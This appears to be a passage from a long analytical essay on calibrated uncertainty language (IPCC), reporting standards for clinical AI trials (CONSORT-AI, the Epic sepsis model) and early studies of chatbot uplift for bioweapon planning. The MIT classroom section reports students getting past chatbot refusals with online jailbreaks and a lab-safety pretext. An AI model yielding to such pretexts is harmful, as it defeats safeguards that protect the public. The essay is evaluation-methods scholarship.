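*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) turned the three scales into a sequence. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust. They consider its type, quality and consistency as well as its amount, so ten weak studies that share a flaw do not make robust evidence. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high.

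Authors use the two ratings to choose a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. The note contains no formula for this step, only the rule that confidence should rise with evidence and agreement. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report the two ratings without a confidence level. Confidence levels no longer correspond to odds, and Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors not to treat them as probabilities.

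Authors go on to likelihood only if they can put a probability on the outcome, from statistics, model runs or a formal survey of experts. They should normally have high or very high confidence in the finding before they do. The terms have fixed ranges, with slightly fuzzy edges:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
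| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so something "likely" may also be "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues forbade using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know", because saying something has a 50 percent chance is a definite claim.

Every key finding also needs a traceable account in the chapter, where the authors describe the evidence, the standards they applied to it, and how they reconciled conflicting results. Both earlier notes had asked for this, but according to Swart and colleagues, authors did not provide it in 2001 or 2007. The account takes more work than any other part of the scheme and is probably the most valuable part, because an outsider can't check a confidence level without knowing how the authors reached it.

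Groups tend to converge on a view and then become too sure of it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested that each author write down a private estimate before any discussion. They also advised authors to rate a cause and its effect separately. For example, a team might be very sure what a collapsing ice sheet would do to a coast, but much less sure that the ice sheet will collapse.

### The case for different languages

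Swart and colleagues, writing before the 2010 note, doubted that the groups should converge at all. They thought a single scale would hide from readers that the groups were uncertain about different kinds of things. One of their examples is the IPCC's emissions scenarios, which describe several possible futures without assigning them probabilities. Schneider and others wanted probabilities added to help policymakers. Swart and colleagues replied that this would turn the scenarios into forecasts, which their creators had never tried to make. They preferred that authors explain what would have to happen for costs or emissions to be high or low, and describe how they had produced each important number.

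Three of the four had contributed to Working Group III, so they were partly defending their own group's practice. They concede that a policymaker who sees "likelihood" in one volume and "confidence" in another may assume that the first is more objective, though both depend on the authors' judgement. The 2010 scheme partly addresses their objection, because a group with no basis for a probability can report only confidence, or only evidence and agreement. Their point about human choice still stands, and it applies directly to AI misuse. Whether a model can explain a laboratory technique depends on the model, but the chance of an attack also depends on what attackers, developers and governments decide to do.

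### How readers and delegates used the words

Defining a word does not ensure that readers will use the definition. Researchers asked participants at a United Nations climate conference what probability they took "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" to mean. Those who had read the IPCC's 2001 report, which defined such terms, gave similar probabilities to those who had not. Swart and colleagues conclude that the scale is more useful for keeping authors consistent than for correcting readers' interpretations. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that readers may interpret the same term differently depending on how serious the outcome seems. This is a particular worry when the outcome is an epidemic.

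The scheme can also lead to arguments when governments approve the summary of each IPCC report, sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes the online session in July and August 2021 at which governments approved the latest physical science summary. Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly challenged wording that was not on the official scales. They objected to "unequivocally" in the headline statement on human influence, and elsewhere to "dominant", on the grounds that it was not calibrated language. Germany instead asked why the authors had called one finding "virtually certain" when they could have stated it as a fact.

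*Uncertainty* treats the Saudi interventions as a way to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings that were hard to quantify. A meeting record can't prove that motive, and asking for consistent terms is reasonable in itself. The headline statement also survived with small changes. A less visible effect may be larger. Some authors keep contentious findings out of the summary because they expect a fight.

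An assessment can also omit findings that don't fit the scales. The 2007 assessment could not rate how fast polar ice sheets might break up, so it left rapid ice flow out of its sea-level projections and noted the omission. Anyone who planned sea defences from the projected range alone would have missed one of the most serious possibilities. In response, the 2010 note urged authors to describe unlikely but severe outcomes, in words if they had no numbers.

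### A vague claim about an AI model, rewritten

The scheme is easiest to judge through an example. The evidence in this one is invented, and no assessment body has issued these ratings. Suppose a developer announces that its new model "could meaningfully assist with biological weapons". Four separate teams have given the model written tests on faulty laboratory experiments, and it beat the average specialist by a wide margin each time. In two small trials, beginners with the model did somewhat better at harmless laboratory work than beginners with only a search engine, and most of the specialists who reviewed the trials accept that the gain was real. Nobody has tested whether such help would enable a beginner to complete all the steps to a weapon, and specialists disagree about whether it would.

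The developer's one sentence contains at least three findings:

| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model diagnoses faulty experiments, as described in writing, better than the average specialist | Robust | High | High | Very likely (90–100%) to do so again on a similar new test |
| The model helps beginners with harmless laboratory work | Medium | Medium | Medium | Not given |
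| The model makes beginners more able to produce a weapon | Limited | Low | Not given | Not given |

The traceable account would name the tests and who wrote them, record whether the model's safeguards were switched on, and explain why two small trials count as "medium" evidence rather than "limited". A critic could then dispute one rating without rejecting the rest. A separate finding, with its own ratings, would cover whether a beginner could obtain the model without its safeguards.

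The blank cells in the last row do not mean that the danger is small. A developer might still add safeguards because of that row, since the harm would be so great. The ratings only prevent the developer from using the strong evidence in the first row to support the claim in the last.

### The International AI Safety Report

AI now has an assessment that partly resembles the IPCC's. Governments asked for it after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The first full edition, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drew on 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Like the IPCC, it summarises research without recommending policies. But its independent writers decide the final wording, so governments can't block a sentence, and they haven't agreed to the text as they do with the IPCC's summaries.

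In a note in the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) discussed o3, an OpenAI model announced after the report was written. He wrote that earlier gains in science and programming had produced more evidence of cyber and biological risks, but that no information yet confirmed or ruled out major new risks from o3. The report's experts also said they still disagreed on questions "minor and major".

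On biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mostly uses ordinary cautious language. It describes "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI raises the overall risk, and attributes to "some experts" the view that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. One recent study found that AI helped substantially on stand-in tasks for acquiring a weapon, while earlier studies found little or no help. The report notes that the earlier results may mislead because the samples were small, the participants may not have been typical, and the models soon went out of date. These reasons provide a good part of a traceable account, but a reader can't tell how many experts "some" means, or whether the uncertainty comes mainly from thin evidence or from experts who interpret the same evidence differently. More studies would help with thin evidence but might not settle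 differences in interpretation.

The 2026 edition uses the phrase "could not rule out" when describing developers' tests. In the IPCC's 2007 report, the physical scientists similarly wrote that warming well above 4.5 degrees from a doubling of carbon dioxide "cannot be excluded". This is an honest way to describe the limits of a test, but it could mean a 1 percent chance or a 30 percent one.

The cyber chapter comes closer to the IPCC's style. One table rates how much AI contributed to recent trends in attacks and gives reasons. AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, because it can clearly do the task and several sources report attackers using it. The rating for influence operations is "likely", based only on reports of use. For data theft, AI's contribution "appears to be limited". The table attaches no probabilities to these terms, so they lack the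 fixed meanings of the IPCC's scale. The chapter also warns that a recorded rise in attacks may partly reflect better detection.

Ratings of evidence and agreement would suit both chapters and would take the writers little effort. Probabilities are harder to justify for biological attacks, although forecasters have tried to estimate them. Whatever terms the writers choose, they will have to revise them far more often than climate scientists, whose early assessments came five or six years apart. In February 2026 the writers could still state that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a complete real-world cyberattack, but the Hugging Face break-in came five months later.

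## Clinical AI from 1996: common rules for reporting trials

The IPCC asked its authors for a traceable account of every key finding but did not get one in 2001 or 2007. Medical researchers addressed a similar problem with a checklist. In 1996 a group of trial specialists published CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which lists what a paper on a randomised trial must disclose. As Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, the 2010 version has 25 items. They include how the researchers assigned patients to groups, who knew which treatment each patient was getting, how many patients dropped out, and what harms occurred. Many medical journals endorse CONSORT, and research has found that trial reports improved after its introduction.

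A complete report can still describe a bad trial, but it lets readers see what was wrong. This was a modest aim for drug trials, where researchers already agreed that they needed to find out what happened to patients. Developers of medical AI were used to a different idea of what counted as proof.

### Accuracy and benefit

Machine-learning developers usually test a diagnostic model on stored scans or records with known diagnoses, and report how often the model is right. Clinical researchers want to know whether patients do better when their doctors use the model. An accurate model helps only if its output reaches the doctor in time, the doctor believes it and acts differently as a result, and the change benefits the patient. For example, a model that correctly identifies an infection after the doctor has started treating it does not help the patient.

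In 2019 very little published evidence went beyond the first step. Liu and colleagues searched the main US trial registry that May and found 316 trials of AI systems. Researchers had completed 62 of them and published results for seven. Only two of the seven papers referred to CONSORT.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems released a model that predicted sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model updated each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. More than half of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's record-keeping software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters.

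Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model gets 1, and a coin toss gets 0.5. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, they got 0.63.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers had defined sepsis differently. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill inconsistently, and clinicians miss cases. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health authorities, and removed scores that came after a clinician had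 acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition did not matter to hospitals or patients.

The Michigan paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), also gives figures closer to what a hospital would want to know. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of all hospital stays and still missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Most importantly, the model caught just 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics, or 7 percent of all patients with sepsis. These were the only patients an alert could have helped much.

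Outside tests of the same model besides Michigan's produced areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). A hospital therefore could not have relied on Epic's figure or on Michigan's to predict how well the model would work on its own patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It trained this version on a clinical definition of sepsis and let hospitals tune it to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, and beat the original at every site.

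It still produced many false alarms. Hospitals would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The test may also have been circular, because Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might have prompted those orders. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that this effect was small. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

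### Negotiating CONSORT-AI

By the time of the Michigan study, an international group had written an extension of CONSORT for trials of AI. Its fifteen-member steering group first looked for gaps in the few published trials and in an earlier review of AI for medical imaging. After consulting 19 other experts, it had 29 candidate items. The group also wrote a companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, for trial protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial begins. Twenty-six of the 29 items were candidates for both guidelines.

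The group then ran a Delphi survey, which collects the views of many experts without a meeting. Participants answer the same questionnaire privately, the organisers tally the answers, and participants answer again, usually after seeing how the group responded. This lets a junior statistician disagree with a famous professor without having to argue with them, and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The IPCC advises authors to write down private estimates before a discussion for the same reason.

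The organisers invited 169 people, and 103 took part in the first round: doctors, statisticians, computer scientists, company representatives, journal editors, regulators, lawyers, funders and patients. They rated each item from 1 to 9, where 7 or above meant critical, and could add comments or skip items. Participants also proposed 12 more items. Ninety-one of the 103 completed the second round.

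In January 2020, 31 of the participants met for two days in Birmingham, England. For each of the 41 items, they reviewed the survey scores and comments, discussed the item, and voted anonymously. The steering group had decided in advance that an item needed 80 percent of the vote to pass. An item on how researchers handle poor-quality input data got 77 percent, one vote short. After a long discussion and some rewording, the group agreed unanimously to vote again, and the item passed with 97 percent.

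Finally, 34 people who had not been at the meeting tried out the checklist, and the organisers changed only the wording in response. The result, published in September 2020, had 14 items.

A Delphi survey measures agreement among the people the organisers invite. Here the steering group chose most of them, partly through its own contacts, and a relatively small group had written the first list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that participants had few finished trials to learn from, but chose to write the rules early because companies were rushing to bring products to market. The working group did include editors at the *Lancet* and *JAMA* journals and staff of the US and UK medical regulators, who could enforce the rules.

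### What the AI items ask for

Several of the 14 items cover basic facts, such as the AI's purpose and intended users. The more demanding ones cover ways that software differs from a drug.

Researchers must state which version of the algorithm they used, whether earlier studies had tested that version, and whether it changed during the trial. A company can update a model before a trial starts, even after the study that justified it, whereas a drug's formula stays the same.

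The checklist also requires researchers to report which inputs were eligible, how they obtained them, and what happened when inputs were poor or missing. A patient may qualify for a trial but have a scan that is too blurred for the AI to read. If researchers leave out such scans without saying so, the AI will look better in the trial than it does in a clinic, where somebody still has to diagnose that patient.

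A third group of items covers how people interact with the AI. If an endoscopist has to choose which video clips to give the system, readers need to know how much skill that takes. They also need to know how people used the output. For a skin cancer detector that gives a probability, the report should include the probability at which surgeons removed a mole. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a mistake came from the AI or from the person using it.

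Under the checklist, researchers also report the AI's errors and how they found them, or explain why they did not look. Participants in the survey and the meeting repeatedly raised this subject. They worried that AI can fail in ways a doctor would not notice, and that a hospital network could repeat the same mistake on thousands of patients. For the last item, researchers state whether others can obtain the AI or its code.

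The Birmingham group also considered systems that keep learning after release, but left them out because medicine had no real examples yet. That was reasonable in January 2020, but three years later doctors and patients were using chatbots that developers updated every few months.

### What trial reports disclosed

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) checked 65 trials published in the two years after the CONSORT-AI checklist appeared. The median trial satisfied 90 percent of the 51 items, including the original CONSORT ones. Only 10 of the 65 papers reported using CONSORT-AI. Of the 52 journals that published them, only two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it, while 28 required the general CONSORT checklist.

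Compliance was high even though few papers mentioned the guideline, which suggests that much of what it requires was already normal practice. Papers whose authors said they had used CONSORT-AI satisfied a median of 96 percent of items, compared with 84 percent for papers that mentioned no guideline. This doesn't prove that the checklist helped, because careful researchers are probably more likely both to use a checklist and to write a full report.

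The median also doesn't show the most serious gap, which is that only 20 percent of the trials met the item on the algorithm's version. A hospital that reads a paper without this information cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested. Several of the reviewers had helped write CONSORT-AI, and they openly reported this failure and the items they found hard to apply.

Later reviews found lower compliance. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, examined 19 trials and judged that they adequately reported 65 percent of the AI-specific items. Protocols adequately reported 68 percent, and only 5 of 21 included a plan for analysing the AI's errors.

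*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 74 reports of generative AI trials, nearly all of them involving large language models. Only 33.8 percent fully reported how people interacted with the AI when entering information. None fully reported how the researchers handled poor-quality input, the subject of the item that had narrowly failed its first vote in Birmingham.

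The three reviews gave these figures for the items that matter most:

| What the report should state | AI trials, 2020–22 | Primary care trials, to 2024 | Generative AI trials, 2022–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Which input data were eligible | 74% | 26% | 4% |
| How researchers obtained and selected input data | 97% | 68% | 12% |
| How they handled poor or missing input data | 63% | 11% | 0% |
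| Human interaction with the AI over input data | 97% | 79% | 34% |
| How the output affected decisions | 100% | 74% | 51% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 11% | 36% |
| Access to the AI or its code | 42% | 16% | 42% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the reviewers marked differently. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to a trial. Ko and colleagues broke each item into separate questions and gave credit only if a report answered all of them. With partial credit, their figure for human interaction rose from 34 to 69 percent. Their figure for poor-quality input rose only to 5 percent, so strict marking does not explain that gap.

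Ko and colleagues think the checklist is partly to blame. Its writers had in mind inputs such as scans, whose resolution researchers can measure in advance. In a trial of a chatbot, the input is whatever a participant types, and nobody can screen it before the trial starts. Researchers could still say whether participants typed freely or used a template, and what guidance they received. Only 6 of 38 reports on tools for the public fully explained how the AI's answers contributed to users' decisions, while all 23 reports on tools for clinicians did.

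An author can also comply with a checklist item without identifying the AI. Several models that performed differently were called "GPT-4", and the same model can behave differently on a website than when programmers connect to it directly. The checklist has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or researcher gives the model, and only 20 of the 74 reports included it. It also has no item for settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Ko and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o the same four emergency cases hundreds of times. When it had information from a physical examination, its leading diagnosis was always right at the lowest temperature but only 89 percent of the time at a higher one.

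These details matter as much in an uplift trial, where participants also type whatever they like into a chatbot. Capability testers have since borrowed from medicine's reporting rules. STREAM draws on them, and the 153-person laboratory trial with novices used CONSORT.

### Simulated patients and real ones

Two medical studies published in 2026 show how much the two ideas of proof can still differ. On 22 October, *Science* published Microsoft's evaluation of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

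The evaluation used a benchmark built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the project, describes the benchmark. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary of the case and has to ask for anything else. A second AI model has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. The benchmark scores both the final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and tests. This format is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because knowing what to ask is much of a doctor's skill.

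MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83 percent of the cases. Park (2026), writing for the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that general physicians got 22 percent right unaided and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the system got 80 percent right and physicians 47 percent.

The choice of baseline makes the system look somewhat better than it should. Sizov (2026) points out in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA that specialists or teams of doctors normally handle cases this hard, and the comparison included neither. Sizov adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's panel arrangement added a further gain. Neither point casts doubt on the system's skill at these cases. But no patient's treatment depended on its answers, so the study could not show whether anyone would recover sooner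 or avoid a harmful test. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

In the other study, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers and colleagues report a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support read one group's scans, and two radiologists without AI read the other's. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and produced no more false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, the medical outlet ecancer reported.

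Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These include tumours that screening missed and tumours that grew quickly, so a fall in their number is a better sign that screening is catching the dangerous ones. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. They are so rare that even a trial of this size could not establish whether AI reduces them, and the trial did not show whether fewer women died.

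The Swedish result is much less striking than Microsoft's, but it is a better guide to what would happen if a clinic adopted the system, because the trial had a randomised control group and the women were ordinary patients at ordinary screenings. However, following women from one screening to the next takes years, and the AI can go out of date in that time, whereas Microsoft could rerun its benchmark on models from several companies.

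Many trials fall between these two. The largest group in Martindale and colleagues' review tested AI that highlights suspicious growths during an endoscopy. These trials involve real patients, but they typically measure how many growths doctors find rather than how many patients go on to get cancer.

### Who enforces what

A paper can satisfy every item of CONSORT-AI and still describe a trial too small to support a conclusion. The median trial in Martindale and colleagues' review had 186 participants, and most trials took place at a single site. Neither Martindale and colleagues nor Ko and colleagues assessed whether the trials were biased. Both groups' percentages measure how completely the trials were reported, not how well the AI works.

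Journals are in the best position to enforce good reporting, because an editor can refuse to consider a paper until its authors complete the checklist. Trials in journals that required the general CONSORT checklist satisfied a median of 92 percent of items, compared with 82 percent in other journals, though stricter journals may attract better papers. After publishing its guideline, the CONSORT-AI group wrote to the editors of more than 110 journals, but this had little effect on the journals' rules. Martindale and colleagues suggest that submission systems could automatically give authors the right checklist once they select the type of study. Funders could also make compliance a condition of a grant.

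Other people judge whether the evidence is good enough. Regulators decide whether a company may sell a medical device, expert panels decide what to recommend to doctors, and hospitals decide what to buy and use. The US and UK regulators and the World Health Organization have all referred to CONSORT-AI in their documents, but referring to a reporting guideline does not set a minimum standard of benefit.

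Hundreds of hospitals began using the sepsis model before outsiders had properly tested it. Singh concluded that clinical software needed more regulatory oversight. According to Wong and colleagues, hospitals still commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients. At the four health systems in their study, the score at which the new model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100. A hospital that copied another's alert setting could therefore miss many cases or give its staff too many alarms to handle.

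## The first bioweapon-planning studies, 2023 to 2024

A chatbot can answer questions about dangerous biology without making anyone more able to start an outbreak, just as a sepsis model can score well without helping patients. Between June 2023 and January 2024, three teams of researchers published early studies of whether chatbots gave would-be attackers real help. The studies tested models that developers have long since replaced, and they assessed only written answers. They are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers took up their arguments about control groups, statistical significance and tacit knowledge.

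### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise from a course at MIT. Students and instructors without scientific training formed three groups of three or four. Each group had one hour, one computer and a choice of chatbots, including GPT-4 with a limit of 25 questions. They asked the chatbots to help them plan a pandemic, then told the class what they had learned.

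The chatbots suggested four viruses and described in outline how someone might obtain them. Two groups got past occasional refusals with jailbreaks freely available online, which are prompts worded to defeat a model's safeguards. The third group repeatedly told the chatbots that it was worried about laboratory leaks and met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents.

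No group worked without a chatbot, and nobody scored the answers. The students could also use search engines on their own devices. Soice and colleagues called the exercise qualitative, conceded that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through causing a pandemic, and pointed out an essential requirement that the chatbots had missed. They published anyway because they found the answers alarming enough to justify a warning.

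The exercise is good evidence that the 2023 safeguards were easy to get around, which can be shown without a control group. It is weak evidence of uplift because the students might have found the same material with an hour of ordinary searching.

### Fifteen attack plans at RAND

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, RAND researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) added the missing comparison between planning with and without a language model. Twelve teams of three each played attackers in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult bent on global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model. The researchers used two different models and assigned access at random. Teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan.

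Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored each plan alone, met for two days to hear the lowest and highest scorers explain themselves, and then scored again. This was a version of the Delphi method that the CONSORT-AI group had used. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological score B and the operational score O into a viability score:

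V = √(B × O)

A plan that scores 4 for biology and 9 for operations gets 6 overall, not the ordinary average of 6.5, because strong operations can't fully make up for weak biology.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, teams with a model averaged 3.30, and no team's plan was good enough to carry out. The difference of 0.22 had a p-value of 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time.

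A team's membership seemed to matter much more than whether it had a language model. The twelve teams' scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. Scores varied even more among three extra teams, all of which had a model. Two of these teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at jailbreaking, got the highest score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the model. Only four specialists graded that plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

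### A hundred people at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared the same month and described a larger trial, in which participants worked alone. Fifty were biologists with PhDs and professional lab experience, and fifty were student-level participants who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet and the other half to use only the internet, which left 25 people in each of four conditions.

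The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage from first idea to release. Each task covered a different organism and process, so that no participant would learn a complete route to a weapon. Sessions lasted up to five hours. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how hard they found the tasks.

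With GPT-4, the biologists' accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI found no clear change on the other three measures. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction described below. OpenAI summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

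### Why nobody could combine the results

| | Soice and colleagues | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9–12, in three groups | 45, in 15 teams | 100, working alone |
| Comparison | None | Internet only | Internet only |
| AI models | Several public chatbots | Two unnamed models with safeguards | GPT-4, in a version without refusals for the biologists |
| Time | 1 hour | Up to 80 hours each over 7 weeks | Up to 5 hours |
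| Task | Ask chatbots for help | Write an attack plan | Answer five set questions |
| Grading | None | Eight specialists judged feasibility, 1–9 | Specialists used a fixed rubric, 1–10 |
| Effect of AI | Not measured | −0.22 | Accuracy +0.88 (biologists), +0.25 (students) |

RAND's teams used models that refused many requests, and several teams with one of these models gave up on it and went back to Google. The study in effect tested what an attacker could get from a product with safeguards. OpenAI's biologists had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, so that study tested what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed. A developer needs to know both, but neither result can be used to check the other.

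The same problem affects OpenAI's own trial, because the students used the standard version of the model. About 10 percent of their conversations included a refusal, compared with 1 percent of the biologists'. The biologists may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their model refused less often.

The two studies also used different grading criteria. RAND's specialists judged whether a whole plan would work. OpenAI's rubric gave points for specific steps, and a participant who missed an early step got no points for later ones. Walsh (2024), who compared the studies for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Walsh also wanted to know why plans failed, since two bad plans can get the same score for unrelated reasons.

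Mouton and colleagues kept their two models anonymous so that readers would not draw conclusions about particular products. As a result, nobody could repeat the test or tell which generation of models it described. The CONSORT-AI checklist requires reports of medical trials of AI to state the algorithm's version, but capability testers had no such checklist until later.

Finally, RAND had tested planning and OpenAI had tested access to information, and participants in both trials only had to write, not make anything. Walsh thought that both organisations had claimed too much given this limit, and quoted RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack".

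### The dispute over "not significant"

OpenAI measured five outcomes on five tasks for two groups of people, which makes 50 possible comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, each with the usual 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. To guard against this, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 50 comparisons, each result would need a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05 to be statistically significant.

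Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. That correction suits a researcher who tries many comparisons with no particular hypothesis and reports whichever one stands out, but OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested nothing else. Marcus thought that OpenAI had hidden a real effect, probably by accident.

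OpenAI's choice was more defensible than this suggests. Accuracy was one of five measures it had listed, and dropping the correction after seeing which total was significant would have drawn the opposite complaint. It used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and so make it easier to detect. It also disclosed the uncorrected result, which is how Marcus knew about it. The dispute would probably not have arisen if OpenAI had named one main outcome in advance. Marcus recommended a single preregistered test with a larger group of experts.

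Marcus also looked at how many biologists scored at least 8 out of 10, a level OpenAI had chosen as worrying. On each of the five tasks, more biologists reached it with GPT-4 than without. Marcus compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, that group would have an advantage on every task. On one task, four of 25 biologists reached the level with GPT-4 and one of 25 without it. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 17 percent of the time.

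Marcus's point about null results was stronger. A trial that finds no effect does not show that none exists, and with 25 people per condition OpenAI could detect only very large effects. OpenAI acknowledged this limit and wrote that standard statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, while missing a real effect may be far more harmful when a model is dangerous. It interpreted its results as a sign that GPT-4 without refusals may help experts find information about biological threats. OpenAI and Marcus therefore disagreed less than the headlines suggested, though "at most a mild uplift" is a strong claim for a study that could not put a tight upper limit on the effect.

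RAND's result has the same weakness. Mouton and colleagues' figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. They estimated that they could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would take ten times the sample. The smallest detectable difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so the sample would probably need to be nearer twenty times as large. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

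A larger sample would have been the usual remedy, but OpenAI had kept its sample small partly for security. Each trial teaches a new group of people something about biological weapons, and that number grows as other companies run their own trials. A statistician and a biosecurity officer could therefore reasonably disagree about how many participants to recruit. OpenAI required background checks and confidentiality agreements, and confiscated the biologists' phones during sessions.

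### Weak evidence and missing steps

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published research and concluded that it did not support the popular concern about biorisk from AI. They found four studies of whether language models help people plan attacks: the three above and Anthropic's short account of tests on its Claude 3 model. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without fully describing its methods. The four studies relied heavily on one company, Gryphon Scientific, which took part in all of them except the MIT exercise.

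Peppin and colleagues also objected that the threat models were incomplete. Getting information is an early step in an attack, which also requires obtaining materials, producing the organism and releasing it. They knew of no study that measured how help with information changes the chance of completing the final step. AI safety papers and older research on managing biological risks rarely cited each other. Peppin and colleagues recommended studying the whole process and giving more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology, though they judged the current ones too unreliable to pose much danger.

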